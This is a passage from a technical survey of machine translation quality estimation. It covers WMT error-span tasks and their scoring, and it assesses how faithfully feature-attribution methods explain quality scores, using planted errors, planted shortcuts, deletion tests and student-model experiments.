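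Another approach is to ask a large language model to list the errors. GEMBA-MQM, for example, prompts GPT-4 to identify error spans and give their types and severities. In the 2023 competition, the Korea University team KUNMT first used separate models to detect errors, locate them and rate their severity. It then had GPT-4 revise the results, with one prompt giving it the role of an annotator and another the role of a checker. A large language model prompted this way needs no error labels for training, which had been a main attraction of attribution methods.

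The 2023 task scored spans by character. A character that both the system and the annotator mark earns 1 point if they agree on the severity and 0.5 if they don't. Precision is the total points divided by the number of characters the system marked, and recall is the total points divided by the number the annotator marked.

Suppose an annotator marks "Austria" (7 characters) and "in withdrawal" (13 characters) as major errors in the sentence about the Serbian troops. A system marks "Austria" as minor and "withdrawal" (10 characters) as major. It earns $0.5 \times 7 + 10 = 13.5$ points, which gives

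$$\text{precision} = \frac{13.5}{17} \approx 0.79, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{13.5}{20} \approx 0.68, \qquad F_1 \approx 0.73.$$

The real systems did far worse than this. These are the F1 scores that Blain and colleagues report:

| System | English–German | Chinese–English | Hebrew–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbabel–IST (xCOMET) | 0.273 | 0.288 | 0.279 |
| NJUNLP | 0.284 | – | – |
| HW-TSC | 0.166 | 0.235 | 0.266 |
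| KUNMT (with GPT-4) | 0.214 | 0.210 | – |
| Baseline | 0.167 | 0.219 | 0.227 |

Most systems had higher recall than precision, so they marked too much text as errors. The two best systems for English–German also labeled most errors as major, although the annotators had marked only slightly more major errors than minor ones.

These scores are not comparable to the recall figures from 2022. The explanation task gave the scoring program the number of wrong words in each sentence and excluded sentences without errors. A span detector must predict whether there is an error, where it begins and ends, and how serious it is.

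### Later error-span tasks

WMT ran the error-span task again in 2024, for English–German, English–Spanish and English–Hindi. CometKiwi, whose attention-based explanations had won most of the 2022 explanation task, served as the baseline for finding spans.

In 2025, WMT merged its competitions for translation metrics and quality estimation. The merged competition had tasks for predicting scores, finding error spans and correcting translations (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Every team in the span task used a large language model, and the baselines used xCOMET. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* describes fine-tuning Gemma 3 to write out error spans with their severities and categories. Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, instead used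 OpenAI's o3 and focused on the format of its answers. Prompted models such as GEMBA-v2, which used GPT-4.1 mini, also competed in score prediction.

Lavie and colleagues found large gaps between the systems and human annotators, and large differences between languages. The test was harder than in 2023 because the organisers chose texts for their translation difficulty, the segments were longer, and there were sixteen language pairs. For some languages with little training data, such as Maasai, annotators often marked the whole segment as one error.

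WMT (2026) covers 21 language pairs and has tasks for finding error spans, predicting scores, identifying translations without errors and building difficult test cases. None of them requires attributions, so the 2022 task is still the last at WMT to test them.

Span scoring has also changed. The WMT rules for the span task match each predicted span with at most one human span and average over spans instead of characters, so one very long error no longer outweighs many short ones. A minor error counts a quarter as much as a major one. Systems report omissions in a separate field, so they don't have to mark a correct word next to the gap.

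The 2026 rules also turn the spans into a sentence score, unless a team opts out:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\; 100 - 10 \times \text{major errors} - 2.5 \times \text{minor errors}).$$

A single major error covering the whole segment gives a score of 0. If a system marks "Austria" as minor and "in withdrawal" as major, the translation scores 87.5. This procedure calculates the score from the marked words, so anyone can see exactly how many points each error deducted. An attribution method instead starts with a score and looks for the words that produced it.

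### Finding errors and explaining scores

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras used attributions to find errors without paying for word labels, but that reason for using them is much weaker now. Large collections of expert error marks are public, synthetic labels are cheap, and prompted language models need no labels for training. Even in 2021, NICT-Kyoto's entry, which used synthetic labels, beat the best attribution entry by 0.07 to 0.18 in AUC, with the widest gap on the two language pairs without human ratings.

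Attributions may still be worth using for someone who already runs a small quality model, because extracting its attention weights takes almost no extra computation, while a large language model may be too slow or expensive for millions of sentences. Neither option is reliable for languages that barely appear in the underlying model's training data. Zerva and colleagues noticed that results for Yoruba seemed to depend on whether the model's pretraining data included Yoruba, and the same problem could affect span detectors.

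However, a better error detector does not explain another model's score. If a quality model had learned the crude rule about numerals, a good span detector would still mark "Austria" and "in withdrawal" in the sentence about the Serbian troops. Those marks would be useful to a translator, but they would not show a developer that the quality model had reacted to "20". The developer would need a faithful attribution for that, and would still have to work out which attribution method to trust, even if other systems find errors better.

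Even xCOMET's error spans may not explain its score. Lavie and colleagues call the model explainable because it identifies errors along with the score. But the spans and the score are two outputs of one network, and training both to match human judgements does not force the score to depend on the spans, so the score could fall because of a word that the model doesn't mark.

When the score is calculated from the spans, as under WMT's 2026 rules, the spans do fully explain the score, but they don't explain why the system marked them. An attribution method could be applied to that decision instead, for example to see whether a system marked "Austria" because of the Romanian word for "Austrians" or because the English phrase is unusual. Error labels would be a poor reference for checking these attributions, because the evidence that a word is wrong is often in other words.

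## Planted errors

Human error marks depend on who makes them, and they don't show whether the quality model reacted to the marked words. Planting an error in a correct translation avoids both problems. The experimenter knows where the error is and has the same sentence with and without it, so running the quality model on both versions shows whether the error changes the score.

### The procedure

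Take the correct translation "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians" and change "Austrians" to "Bulgarians". If $x^T$ is the correct version and $\tilde{x}^T$ the corrupted one, the score falls by

$$\Delta = M(x^S, x^T) - M(x^S, \tilde{x}^T).$$

The experimenter keeps the sentence only if $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold set in advance, then applies the attribution method to the corrupted version and checks whether "Bulgarians" ranks first.

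If the model scores the correct version 0.8 and the corrupted one −0.9, the substitution caused the whole drop of 1.7, because the inputs differ in only one word. If the model had learned only the crude rule about numerals, it would give both versions the same score and the experimenter would discard the sentence, whereas a test with human labels would have kept it.

The correct version should also have a high score. If it scored −0.5 and the error lowered that to −0.9, most of the low score would have some other cause, and a faithful method might rank another word first.

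A test of integrated gradients needs a baseline that does not reveal which word was planted. The correct translation is a natural choice, because the experimenter wants to know why the corrupted version scores lower, but it reveals the planted word if both versions have the same number of tokens. In that case, only the embeddings of the planted word differ between them. The formula multiplies each slope by the distance from the baseline, which is zero everywhere else, so the planted word would get all the attribution whatever the model did.

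Filtering by the change in score is practical, at least for serious errors. *xCOMET* (2023), which introduced the error tagger of that name, reports median score drops of about 20 points for planted negations, wrong numbers and wrong names. The same filter would have helped Rei and colleagues separate the synthetic critical errors that COMET failed to detect from those their attribution method missed.

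### A toy task

Fomicheva and colleagues planted errors in Spanish–English news commentary. They took 10,000 human translations for training and 1,000 each for development and testing, then corrupted roughly one word in ten in half of the sentences. Each corruption inserted, deleted or replaced a random word, or swapped two words. They trained the smaller XLM-R to classify whether a sentence contained errors, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97. Since the corruption was the only systematic difference between the two halves, the classifier must have relied on it.

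They then applied the information bottleneck at each layer and averaged the attributions for each type of word. In the later layers, the planted errors received higher attributions than correct words, while the Spanish source words received very little attribution. On real Estonian–English translations, errors also gained attribution in the later layers, but the source words still received a good deal.

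A likely reason is that a random word, unlike the mistaken "pub", usually doesn't fit the English sentence, so the classifier could find the errors without using the Spanish. Testing the classifier with mismatched Spanish sentences would check this. If its F1 stayed near 0.97, the low attributions to the source would be right. The published results cover one attribution method and give only averages by layer, so they don't help rank methods.

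The toy task would also be hard for some methods because a 20-word sentence contains about two planted errors, and either is enough for the answer "contains errors". Leave-one-out could miss both, because removing one leaves the other. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) measured this effect with code words that override a model's usual decision. With one code word, removing it lowered the probability of the decision from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and leave-one-out, LIME and two versions of SHAP all ranked it first in every case. With two code words, either of which was sufficient, removing one left the probability at 0.97 or higher. Leave-one-out ranked the two code words highest in 71 percent of cases, LIME in 89 percent, and both versions of SHAP in 100 percent.

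A test with one planted error per sentence would therefore have missed a real difference between the methods. An experimenter can include both sentences with one error and sentences with more than one, provided each error lowers the score when planted alone.

### More realistic errors

Random corruption rarely produces the mistakes that matter to users. SMAUG, the program behind the synthetic critical errors, makes more convincing ones. Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, describe how it generates and checks five kinds:

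| Error | How SMAUG makes it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | A language model fills in a new name for one in the sentence | The number of names stays the same |
| Wrong number | A language model fills in a new number | The number of numerals stays the same |
| Reversed meaning | A language model adds or removes a negation at a verb | Another model judges that the new sentence contradicts the old one |
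| Added content | A language model fills up to three gaps between words | The sentence changes by at least eight words |
| Deleted content | The program removes the text between two punctuation marks | The removed text is neither too short nor too long |

These checks cannot guarantee a real error. A new name may be a spelling variant of the old one, so SMAUG can also require a difference of at least five characters. That rule would reject a change from "John" to "Mike", because the names differ by only four. Alves and colleagues therefore checked the output by hand and kept about 50 examples of each kind per language pair. SMAUG could not produce wrong names or reversed meanings in Portuguese, because two of its models do not support the language.

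Alves and colleagues' test set has a drawback for testing attribution methods, because it pairs each corrupted human translation with a good machine translation of the same source. The two can differ in wording throughout, so a difference in their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the planted error. They wanted this variety because it stops metrics from succeeding through word overlap with the reference. An attribution test should instead compare the corrupted human translation with its intact original.

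*DEMETR* (2022) provides such minimal pairs by corrupting machine translations. Its errors also have known severities, from a wrong article (minor) to "church" translated as "building" (major) and worse, which could restore some of the information that binary labels lose. An experimenter could plant two errors in one sentence, measure how much each alone lowers the score, and check whether the attribution method ranks the more damaging one higher.

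Newer datasets use prompted language models to create the errors. *XQ-MEval* (2026) marks part of a sentence and has a model add or omit content only within that part, so the error's location is known.

The filter will discard some kinds of error more often than others. Alves and colleagues found that the metrics they tested had most trouble with names and numbers. If a quality model fails to detect most wrong numbers, the filter would remove most of them from the test, while many might remain with another model. Attribution methods can still be compared fairly on the same model, but results for two models would come from different mixtures of errors.

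### Planting features during training

Planted errors are used to test an existing model. Experimenters can get stronger evidence by training a new model on data in which only the planted features predict the answer. According to Sarpong and Commey, this gives a controlled ground truth for what the model relies on, which human rationales alone cannot provide.

The planted feature has to be necessary as well as useful. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) object to an earlier image benchmark, from Yang's (2019) *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, on the grounds that a model could classify its backgrounds perfectly without using the foreground objects that were supposed to matter.

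Zhou and colleagues avoid this by changing the labels first. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the original features don't help predict the new labels. They then alter the inputs to match the new labels, so any model with high accuracy must be using the alterations.

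In one text experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer classified over 97 percent of the test reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles received 8.6 percent of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9 percent share of the words. Recurrent networks carry information between neighbouring positions, so some of the attention on other words may have reflected information from nearby articles. Even so, someone looking at the highlighted words would not have found the rule.

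In a harder version, the articles predicted the label in only one half of each review, and those in the other half were decoys. When the useful articles came first, they received an average of 15.9 percent of the attention over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. In one run, almost all the attention fell on the right words, but this did not persist when Zhou and colleagues retrained the model. Testing an attribution method on a single trained model can therefore be misleading.

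They also tested rationalizers, most of which found the articles almost perfectly in the simple version. With decoys, some selected articles unrelated to the label and missed useful ones.

Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can also use the absence of a feature. If only positive images have a watermark, a blank corner is good evidence for the negative class, and an attribution to that corner is correct. In translation, the absence of errors may explain a high score but has no particular position in the sentence. The test should therefore examine attributions for the corrupted sentence, not for the correct one.

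### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept the original task and added a shortcut to it. They enlarged three text classification datasets by 20 percent with examples in which invented tokens determine the label. The shortcut was a single token, a token that counted only if a second one was present, or two tokens whose order mattered.

Two checks established that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7 percent on new examples whose labels followed the shortcut. Models trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same examples, so the models could not have predicted the labels from the other words.

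The table shows each method's recall at top-K on short film reviews, which is the share of planted tokens that the method ranked among its top K.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered | Recurrent, single | Recurrent, in context | Recurrent, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mean of gradient vector | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
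| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Scoring tokens by the length of the gradient vector is the best method for BERT but among the worst for the recurrent network when the shortcut has two tokens. Using the vector's mean instead gives poor results on BERT. These figures come from one training run per model and might change with another run, since attention varied a lot between runs in the beer reviews.

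On BERT, integrated gradients finds 29 percent of the single tokens with a zero baseline and 71 percent with a baseline made of placeholder tokens. Fomicheva and colleagues also used a zero baseline, so their ranking of integrated gradients in the translation test could depend on that choice, although the effect may differ for hidden states.

LIME does much better on planted shortcuts than on translation errors. An invented token contributes nothing to the sentence, so removing it doesn't damage the sentence the way removing a mistranslated noun may. A good result on planted shortcuts therefore doesn't guarantee a good one on translation errors.

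The same design could still show which attribution methods detect a quality model's reliance on correct words, which human error marks cannot show. An experimenter could lower the training ratings of all translations that contain a numeral, confirm that the resulting model penalises numerals, and check whether an attribution method highlights a correct "20".

### Successors on language models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used less extreme shortcuts on GPT-2, an early generative language model. They inserted actors' names into a small part of a film review dataset, with one name always in positive reviews and another always in negative ones. With shortcuts in 0.3 percent of the training reviews, inserting the wrong actor's name lowered accuracy from 84 to 54 percent on positive test reviews and from 70 to 33 percent on negative ones. Swapping the names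 serves the same purpose as comparing a translation with and without a planted error.

These averages hide differences between reviews. The model classified over half of the positive reviews correctly despite the misleading name, so the name did not always decide the answer. Checking the change in output for each review would show which answers it did decide.

Eshuijs and colleagues compared LIME and integrated gradients with a new method that follows information through the attention heads with the largest direct effect on the answer. LIME and the new method separated shortcut names from random names better than integrated gradients did. LIME needed 3,000 runs of the model per review, while the new method needed only one. Switching off the heads that the new method identified cut the average loss of accuracy from 30 to 6 percentage points, which is separate evidence that those heads carried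 the shortcut.

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) mostly avoid training by setting the weights of small networks by hand, so they know how each network combines its inputs. They also include a text test with a planted trigger for a language model. The benchmark exposed a discrepancy in a popular software library for feature attribution. Similar checks might help explain why integrated gradients performs so differently across translation studies.

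### Costs of artificial errors

Planted errors follow patterns that a model can learn. Zerva and colleagues ran a competition at WMT 2022 to detect translations corrupted with SMAUG. For English–German, a baseline trained on such errors had a Matthews correlation of 0.855, while one trained only on human quality scores had 0.074. For Portuguese–English, the figures were 0.934 and −0.001. The baselines were different models, so training may not explain the whole gap, but Zerva and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the artificial data.

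A quality model trained on synthetic errors, as NICT-Kyoto's was, might detect an inserted phrase by its style, without comparing it with the source. An attribution method that pointed to the planted position would still be correct for that model, but the result would be weak evidence about attributions for natural errors, where the model has to compare the translation with the source.

Deletions are a problem because they leave no word in the translation to highlight. If the experimenter removes "retreating" from the sentence about the Serbian troops, a faithful attribution may fall on the Romanian word that is no longer translated, on "Austrians", or on both. The simplest solution is to leave deletions out of a test that scores only the translated words. Swapped words are also ambiguous, because each is wrong only in relation to the other.

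Even a large fall in the score does not show that the model used only the inserted word. If the planted error turns "Austrians" into "Serbians", so that Serbian troops are pursuing Serbians, the model might lower the score because the new word clashes with "Serbian" earlier in the sentence. The substitution caused the fall, but a faithful method could divide the attribution between the two words and even rank "Serbian" first. The same applies to a clash with a source word, although a test that ignores the source would not penalize the method for it.

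The filter may also favour some methods over others. It measures how the score changes when one word replaces another, which is a form of perturbation much like leave-one-out with the correct word as the replacement. It therefore keeps only sentences where a single substitution has a large effect, the kind of effect leave-one-out is designed to detect. Errors that lower the score only in combination are excluded unless the experimenter plants them together and measures their joint effect.

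## Why a high score does not establish faithfulness

Most comparisons of attribution methods on quality models rely on human error labels alone, without the checks that planted errors make possible. A method that scores well on the labels is good at finding errors. But it explains the model only if those errors caused the model to give the translation a low score, and the method found them because they did.

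### Error detectors that explain nothing

The translation system's word probabilities, embedding alignment and supervised taggers all match the error labels well without explaining the quality model's output.

Embedding alignment needs only a network's hidden states, so a defender of the test cannot object that it has information that attribution methods lack. That objection does apply to the word probabilities, which require access to the translation system, and to the taggers, which learn from thousands of word labels.

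A control experiment would show how much of a method's success depends on the quality score. The experimenter could train a second copy of the model on the same translations with the ratings shuffled, so that it cannot learn which translations are bad, and apply the same attribution method to both. If attention matches the error labels equally well in both copies, the match comes from XLM-R's general knowledge of the two languages. Only a difference between the copies would be evidence about the score.

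The results of the 2021 competition offer some indirect evidence. Its organisers, Fomicheva and colleagues, found that accurate sentence scores did not predict good word scores across all entries. Among the entries that applied attribution methods to an existing quality model, however, teams with more accurate sentence scores tended to have better word scores, as one would expect if the explanations reflected the models' scores. But the three such entries for Romanian–English had very different word scores despite equally accurate sentence scores.

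The best of those entries also shows that a method can get better at finding errors without getting better at explaining a model's score. Treviso and colleagues averaged the word scores from several quality models built on different networks, which raised the AUC on their Romanian–English validation data from 0.81 for the best single model to 0.84. Averaging helps find errors because the models' mistakes partly cancel out. But the average does not explain any one of the models, since one may not have used a word that the others relied on.

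### Quality models that rely on something else

A faithful method can also score badly if the model did not rely on the errors. In *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) found that quality models can predict human scores very well from only the source or only the translation. They also found that certain words in the data tend to occur with high or low scores, which gives a model another shortcut.

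A model given only the source cannot detect translation errors, so it presumably predicts the score from how hard the source is to translate. A model given only the translation can still detect odd English such as "pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", but not a fluent mistake such as a wrong date.

These results show that shortcuts are available, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) provides more direct evidence. It reports that quality models tend to give high scores to fluent, grammatical translations even when they do not preserve the meaning of the source.

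*Semi-Synthetic Parallel Data for Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) describes a similar failure in an English–Hebrew model whose scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.85. When the researchers paired English sentences with random Hebrew ones, the model gave a range of scores instead of consistently giving the worst. After they added 200,000 mismatched pairs to the 200,000 real ones and retrained the model, it gave too many good translations a score of 0, and its correlation barely reached 0.2. The first model may still have compared the two sentences when they were related, because random pairs are unlike anything in its training data.

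Smaller changes give a better idea of what a model reacts to in ordinary translations. In *Pushing the Right Buttons*, Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) automatically edited translations into English that people had rated at least 70 out of 100. Some edits kept the meaning, such as removing punctuation, and others changed it, such as removing "not". They compared the models' scores before and after the edits. Their main model was TransQuest, the design that most of the attribution studies copied, trained on the same human ratings.

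In one Russian–English example, a man called Blackwood says he did not intend to offend Buddhism when he posted an image that caused widespread outrage. TransQuest scores this translation 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit to the translation | New score |
|---|---|
| Remove "not" | 0.82 |
| Remove "December" from the date | 0.82 |
| Insert "party" after "Buddhism" | 0.82 |
| Replace "outrage" with "Ferris" | 0.80 |
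| Replace several words with supposed antonyms | 0.76 |
| Use the Russian source as the translation | 0.83 |

Reversing what Blackwood said lowers the score by 0.01, while replacing the punctuation marks with random ones in a Romanian–English example lowers it by 0.12. Across the test sets, removing negations or substituting antonyms lowered the average score about as little as the harmless edits did, except in Nepali–English, where only four sentences contained a negation. Omitting or inserting words also had little effect, and the model did not reliably penalise an untranslated copy of the source.

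Suppose an annotator marks "party" as an error in the edited sentence. A faithful attribution would give the word little weight, since it hardly changed the score, and the method would therefore do worse when evaluated against the error labels.

In the same experiment, TransQuest's scores fell more, on average, after harmful edits, which changed the meaning, than after harmless ones. For Romanian–English, the mean score was 0.82 for the original translations, 0.80 after harmless edits and 0.74 after harmful ones. For Estonian–English, the figures were 0.81, 0.79 and 0.73. Kanojia and colleagues also tested four other models and found that, for most language pairs, the models that agreed best with human ratings were also best at separating harmful from harmless edits. These results support the claim that accurate models rely at least partly on errors. However, some of the harmful edits rewrote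 much of the sentence, so the averages exaggerate how strongly the model reacts to a single wrong word.

The edited translations also kept high scores, so a test that selected sentences by the model's own score would leave most of them out.

Models can also penalise correct words. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, found significant gender bias in leading quality metrics. Even when context made a person's gender clear, using these metrics to choose between translations led to more wrong word forms for women than for men. If a metric lowers the score of a correct translation because of a feminine ending, a faithful attribution should highlight that ending, even though no annotator would mark it as an error.

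A simple calculation shows how much this could affect a ranking. Suppose a quality model relies on exactly the labelled words in a share $q$ of the sentences, and on words unrelated to the labels in the rest. In the Romanian–English test by Fomicheva and colleagues, random scores had a recall at top-K of 0.33, so a perfectly faithful method would have an expected recall of about

$$q + 0.33\,(1 - q).$$

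Attention reached 0.63 in that test. The perfectly faithful method would beat it only if

$$q > \frac{0.63 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.45.$$

If the model relied on the errors in 40 percent of the sentences, the faithful method would score about 0.60 and rank below attention. Nobody has measured $q$ for these models. Keeping only planted errors that lower the model's score is one way to bring $q$ closer to 1.

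### Tuning with error labels

Attention gains a different advantage from how researchers choose its settings. Treviso and colleagues used error labels to pick the best of 384 attention heads in the XLM-R network, and had 576 to choose from in RemBERT. LIME and leave-one-out had no comparable search. In the comparison by Fomicheva and colleagues, every method except LIME involved choosing a layer.

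Part of the advantage is luck, because if many settings are equally good, the one that does best on the validation data will look better than it is. With 384 independent settings, the best result is on average about 2.9 standard errors too high, compared with about 1.9 for 24 settings, roughly the number available to integrated gradients.

How much this matters depends on the number of labelled sentences. If AUC varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error with 700 sentences is $0.2/\sqrt{700} \approx 0.008$. Choosing the best of 384 settings then raises the top score by about 0.02 through luck, and choosing the best of 24 raises it by about 0.015. With 20 sentences, the standard error is 0.045, and the gains from luck are about 0.13 and 0.09. These are upper estimates, because attention heads in the same network are not independent. Treviso and colleagues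 had 20 labelled sentences each for Russian–German and German–Chinese, which is why they also used validation data from English–German and English–Chinese.

Testing the chosen head on new sentences rules out luck, but the head that best finds errors may still not be the one that most affected the score. Choosing a head by how well it matches the labels is a mild form of training an error detector. The more settings a method has, the further tuning on the labels can move it towards human judgement and away from the model.

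The same attention head ranked first for two language pairs. This is a good reason to believe that the head detects errors, but it does not show that the quality model used that information.

To give every method an equal tuning budget, the experimenter would first need settings to vary for each one. For LIME, these could be the number of samples, how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance, and whether to delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. Leave-one-out could remove phrases as well as words. For integrated gradients, the experimenter could vary the baseline and the layer. The experimenter would then draw the same number of settings at random for each method, choose each method's best on the same labelled sentences, and test it on different ones, ideally in another language pair.

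Two methods given the same number of settings can still differ in how much computation they need and how much they gain from the search. One run of the quality model per sentence yields the weights of all 384 attention heads, while testing 24 settings of LIME on 1,000 sentences, with 3,000 samples each, takes 72 million runs. Attention heads also differ greatly from one another, whereas changing LIME's settings may hardly affect its score. Plotting each method's score against the number of settings tried, starting with a default chosen without labels, would therefore be more informative. If attention led only after 50 heads had been tried, readers could see that its lead came from the search.

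### Noisy labels and different error rates

Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to a method's scores pull its AUC towards 0.50 by a predictable amount. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the words labelled as errors that are actually correct, and $\beta$ the share of the words labelled as correct that are actually errors. When all the words are pooled,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{observed}} = 0.5 + (1 - \alpha - \beta)(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

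Yang and colleagues' stricter annotators cut the share of English–German words labelled as errors from 28 to 10 percent. If every word they labelled as an error had also been labelled as one originally, then $\alpha = 18/28 \approx 0.64$ and $\beta = 0$. A method with a true AUC of 0.90 would then appear to have an AUC of 0.64, and a true gap of 0.10 between two methods would shrink to less than 0.04.

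The same factor applies to every method, so this noise does not change their order. But extra labels can change the order if they follow a pattern that favours some methods over others. For example, when a translator moves a phrase, the software may label a whole run of neighbouring words as errors. A method that spreads its scores over neighbouring words could then do better than one that picks out the single wrong word.

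This is easy to check for Romanian–English and Estonian–English, because the 2021 competition and MLQE-PE contain the same test translations, the first with highlighted errors and the second with post-editing labels. Anyone who has word scores for these translations can compare them with both sets of labels. If two methods rank in a different order under the two sets, their order depends on what counts as an error.

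Differences in error rate cause less trouble when methods are compared on the same sentences, because each method has the same chance of picking an error at random. They matter most when most words are errors. About two thirds of the words in the Nepali–English test are labelled as errors, so a method that highlighted any influential word would usually pick an error. Fomicheva and colleagues acknowledge that this language pair may be less suitable for the test. Correcting for chance makes its results easier to interpret but cannot add information that the labels lack.

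### Deletion tests

Deletion tests need no human labels. The two most common measures are comprehensiveness, the change in the output after deleting the highest-scored words, and sufficiency, the change after deleting everything else. If $r$ is the set of highest-scored words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = M(x) - M(x_{\setminus r}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = M(x) - M(r).$$

For a classifier, $M$ is the probability of the predicted class, and a good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero. According to Nourbakhsh and colleagues, researchers have adapted the idea to translation systems by altering important source words and measuring how far the probability of the system's next word falls, or how much the translation worsens.

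Both measures need careful interpretation when the model scores translation quality. Deleting the errors from a bad translation should raise its score, so good explanations have negative comprehensiveness. Suppose the model gives the sentence about the Serbian troops a score of −0.9, which rises to −0.3 when "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" are deleted. Comprehensiveness is then −0.6, which suggests that these words lowered the score.

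Sufficiency is almost useless as a test here. If the experimenter keeps only "Austria in withdrawal", the score stays low, but it would also stay low if they kept only "Serbian troops started". Almost any three words are a very poor translation of a whole sentence, so nearly every explanation of a low score looks sufficient.

Deleting a word to measure comprehensiveness can itself damage the translation. Kanojia and colleagues' results suggest that this problem matters less than one might expect, at least for TransQuest and single words, because the model barely lowered its score when a random content word was deleted. That is a serious fault in a quality model, but it makes a deletion test easier to interpret. Deleting three or four words at once could still do more harm.

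Deletion tests also favour methods that work by deletion. If the test removes one word, leave-one-out will always score highest, because it ranks words by the same change that the test measures. LIME has a similar advantage when the test removes several words. Error labels and deletion tests therefore have different biases, so a method that does well on both has stronger evidence that it is faithful than a method that does well on only one.

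### Teaching a student model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues proposed another test that doesn't use error labels, for models that translate rather than models that rate translations. They applied eight attribution methods to an existing translation model, the teacher. For every sentence pair, each method produced a map of how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation. They then trained a student model, smaller than the teacher or the same size, from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs and built the maps into its attention. If a method captures how the teacher connects source and translation, its maps should help the student translate.

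The student's attention layers normally compute a matrix of similarities between positions. The researchers combined this matrix with the map by addition, multiplication, averaging or replacement, and multiplication worked best. The table gives BLEU scores for German–English with Marian-MT as the teacher. BLEU measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The reference is a human translation in the first and third score columns and the teacher's own translation in the second.

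| Maps from | In the encoder, human reference | In the encoder, teacher's output | In cross-attention, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 25.8 | 54.6 | 25.8 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 | 25.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 | 24.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 70.0 | 28.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 | 28.5 |
| Length of the gradient vector | 33.8 | 66.6 | 26.1 |
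| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 | 21.8 |

(Layer gradient × activation is gradient times input applied to a hidden layer, and gradient SHAP averages gradients over random baselines. The encoder reads the source, while cross-attention connects the source with the translation as the student writes it.)

The researchers computed the maps using the finished translation and gave them to the student at test time, so the maps leaked information about the answer. They must have leaked more than sentence length, because random maps lowered BLEU to 23.0 and nearly diagonal ones lowered it to 21.6. The large gains therefore do not mean that the student became a much better translator, and the researchers describe the scores as relative indicators of how useful the maps are.

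The ranking resembles the one from error labels, with attention at the top and integrated gradients well below. This agreement has some value because the experiment used no error labels or quality model, and the researchers averaged attention over all heads and layers instead of searching for the best one. The ranking was also much the same when the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

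But the student receives the maps through its attention, which is the most natural place to use attention weights, and the ranking of the methods depends on where the maps are inserted. When the researchers put the same maps into cross-attention, attention and value zeroing no longer helped, while layer gradient × activation and integrated gradients still did. On French–English, integrated gradients gained 4.7 points and attention lost 7.2. The researchers suspect that fixed maps interfere with the student's translation once it departs from the expected one.

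The score also depends on the choice of teacher. With mBART, a larger multilingual model, attention maps lowered the German–English score under three of the four ways of combining them, because mBART's attention gives the last source word a high weight almost regardless of the translation. Value zeroing still worked well with mBART.

A follow-up experiment gives more reason to suspect a shared bias. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another small transformer to predict each method's maps from the source and the translation. The more accurately this transformer recovered the three highest-scored source words for each translated word, the more the method's maps helped the student (correlations of 0.88 to 0.97). They conclude that the student benefits from maps it can imitate. But a map can be easy for a transformer to imitate without being faithful, and some faithful maps may be too irregular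 to imitate easily.

The comparison also applies methods at different layers. Gradient × input, which the table omits, scored 33.7 in the encoder. Layer gradient × activation applies the same formula to the last encoder layer instead of the first, so its four-point lead comes entirely from the layer. The comparison omits LIME because running it would have required too much computation.

Methods that link source words to their translations tend to score well on both this test and the error labels. A mistranslation often shows up as a word without a good counterpart, and a student translation model has to identify which source word to translate next. The agreement between the two is therefore decent evidence that attention carries information about these links, but weak evidence that it explains a quality score. A student without attention layers, or planted errors shown to lower the quality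 model's score, would provide a more independent check.

### What the proponents claimed

Fomicheva and colleagues can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that they claimed only plausibility and did not set out mainly to compare attribution methods. Fomicheva later co-wrote *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022), which repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that people should not be involved in evaluating faithfulness.

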